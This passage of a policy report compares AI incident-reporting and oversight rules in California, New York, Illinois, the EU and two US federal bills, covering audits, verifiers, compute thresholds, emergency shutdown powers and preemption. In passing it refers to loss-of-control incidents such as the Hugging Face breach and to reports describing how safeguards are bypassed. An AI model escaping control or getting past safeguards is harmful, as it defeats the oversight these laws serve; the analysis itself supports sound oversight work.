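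Sorting matters because an office can't investigate every report. Suppose it receives 600 reports a year and has staff for 60 full investigations. It could put cases with a continuing danger first, then behaviour that nobody has reported before, and then familiar faults that are becoming more common. It should also check a small random sample of the 540 reports it set aside. If three out of 27 sampled reports deserved a full investigation, about 60 of the 540 probably did, and the sorting would have missed about as many important cases as it caught.

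Few people have the experience to do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another joined Anthropic.

### Four legal packages compared

CSIS finds that the state laws share their main priorities with international approaches, above all the duty to write and publish a safety framework. The packages differ more in what surrounds that framework:

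| Instrument | California | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois | EU (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one | Under the voluntary code, companies send one to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Testing before release | The company follows its own framework and publishes results | Much the same | Much the same | The company must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks; the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
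| Incident duty | Mostly after death or injury | The same events, with a shorter deadline | Much the same events, with a shorter deadline | Serious incidents; under the code, also some security breaches that injure nobody |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 | None required, though the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Insider protection | For staff who work on the gravest risks | Mainly the state's general whistleblower law | Much as in California | The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |
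| Compute trigger | 10^26 FLOP, with no notice to the state | 10^26 FLOP, with a disclosure statement from large developers | A compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, with notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| Power to act | Fines | Fines | Fines | Fines; the Commission can also demand information and restrict or withdraw a model |

The EU has the most complete set of oversight instruments. It knows who is training large models, and it can evaluate those models itself and take them off the market. The main instrument it lacks is a compulsory audit, which only Illinois has.

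The links between the instruments are weaker than the instruments themselves. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. In the wholesaler's case, the developer could report the borrowed password and then delete the transcripts that the testing institute needed.

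None of the three states requires anyone to create a test based on an incident. In California, a company's safety framework must include criteria for when the company will update it, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). A company could include incidents among those criteria but doesn't have to. The EU's code of practice comes closer, since it lists serious incidents and near misses among the reasons for a company to reassess its framework. But the code is voluntary, and the reassessment applies to the company's own framework, not to its competitors' tests.

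Only Illinois has an independent check on whether incident reports are complete, and even there the law may not require the auditor to make it. California also has no list of large training runs to compare its reports with.

California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on changing the threshold that determines which companies the law covers. But incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised totals. Unless those totals show how much compute went into the models involved, or the two agencies share information, the department will advise the legislature without the most relevant evidence.

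### California's plans for repair

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the events that companies must report, and on placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier company, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

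The panel he appointed reported on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents instead of 15 days, and a wider range of reportable incidents
- licences for auditors, which the state could revoke, and possibly state officials rather than companies deciding who audits whom
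- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
- disclosure of how much compute a company uses to automate AI development
- a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to write baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. An auditor could then judge whether a company's framework is adequate, as well as whether the company followed it.

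Having the state assign auditors would address a weakness that auditors admit. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues. The compute disclosure resembles Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies log what their chips do, and auditors would have to check how the companies classified the chips' work.

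The wider incident definition would probably help most, because it would cover events like the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 did not cover. The shorter deadline would help less, since most of the known delay in 2026 occurred before incidents were detected.

None of this is law yet. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to strengthen the state's rules.

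### A federal bill built on reporting

US Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

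Commerce would decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts. Moran describes the target as high-capability systems. Using capability as the trigger would let officials include an efficient model that took little compute to train, but it could miss models that nobody had tested. Developers would also advise on the criteria that determine their own duties.

The bill would connect testing with reporting by making dangerous capabilities reportable. A company that found in a test that its model could break into power stations would have to tell the government within a week, even if no one had used the model to do so. But as PYMNTS describes it, the bill is about reporting what a company finds, so unless another law required testing, a company that tested its models less would have less to report.

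### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, rests mainly on independent verification. The bill's text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates three tiers. Companies in a higher tier also have the duties of those below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
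| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; register; undergo an annual audit; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
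| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously and report at least every six months |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no audit and no duty to publish a framework.

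The bill's incident definition looks like California's but drops the injury requirement for theft of a model's weights and for loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Members of the public could file reports too, so officials might hear about models whose developers the law didn't cover.

Several provisions link the instruments. The verifier would send its findings to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and proposed an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to study incidents at other companies. A verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter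 to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model provisionally for up to 45 days, and after that for renewable 90-day periods.

The bill also lacks other links between the instruments. The annual audit covers compliance with the company's framework, not the completeness of its incident reports, though a verifier examining how a very large company monitors risk might notice gaps. Only officials with a specific need to know can see incident reports, and the reporting provisions include no way to pass them on to testers or other developers.

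Commerce would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. If public reports showed that distilled models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were causing serious incidents, officials would need a new act of Congress to respond.

### The dispute over state law

The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have *preempted*, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The narrower bill introduced in July would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party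 audits and incident reporting. Carson's group responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Trahan's July summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

Industry argues for a single standard on the grounds that companies can't easily follow many different ones. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said in December that states might define the same AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. Few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations, so his point about small businesses applies more to other state AI laws than to these three. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government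 but objects to freezing state law for years while the technology changes. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

On incident reporting alone, the July bill would improve on all three state laws, because it covers theft of weights and loss of control without requiring an injury. But states would lose the ability to correct its reporting rules. For example, California could not adopt the 48-hour deadline its panel recommends, or respond to a kind of incident that Congress hadn't thought of.

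On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a state requires reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while the federal act allows 72 hours and also covers incidents that injure nobody. The state law would be stricter about time but narrower in scope. A court could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and the second method would probably require companies to follow both. A federal act could avoid some of this difficulty by stating which features to compare.

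### Prospects after the elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Politico reported that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. No text had appeared as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

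None of the federal proposals had become law by late November. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new majority would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump has rejected binding AI rules, and in February his administration told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which included incident reports within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

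Incident reporting may be more likely to pass than most other measures. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs, though not clear ones, that mandatory reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both parties. Moran, who wrote the reporting bill, also helps lead a new cross-party House group that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen. If Congress passed only a reporting duty because it was the easiest part to agree on, the law would lack the audits, tests and registers that make reports reliable.

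### Cost, duplication, secrecy and staff

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This criticism applies more to safety frameworks than to incident reports, which cover events that have already happened. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do.

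Schruers' trade association gives a much larger figure for the cost of state regulation, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a reporting duty for a few large developers.

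Duplicate reports are a more practical problem. A company could soon have to report a serious incident involving a widely used model separately to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different forms and deadlines, while its staff are trying to contain it. If each authority counted the incident separately, the statistics would also show four incidents instead of one. A common form and a shared case number would solve most of this without preemption. The FRONTIER Act already includes part of the solution, since state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports that companies send to Commerce.

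That arrangement would give more people access to sensitive information. A report may describe how to get past a model's safeguards before anyone has fixed them, and a government database of such reports would attract spies and criminals. Limiting the reports to a few officials reduces the danger but keeps the lessons from people who could use them. An authority could write two versions of each report, a full one for investigators and another for testers and other developers that describes the technique but leaves out the victim's name, the customer's data and the developer's trade secrets. If the technique itself is dangerous, the authority might have to withhold it until developers had fixed their models.

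The objection about staff is the hardest to answer. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review every developer's report but let them choose whether to review reports from the public. A busy office would leave the public's reports until last, even though they might be the only source of information about models below the threshold. The bill would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of registration, but Congress could extend it to pay for investigators. If Congress refused, a narrow duty to report serious events, combined with a strict duty to preserve logs, would be better than a broad reporting duty that produced thousands of unread reports. Investigators could examine the logs later, when a pattern emerged or funding became available.
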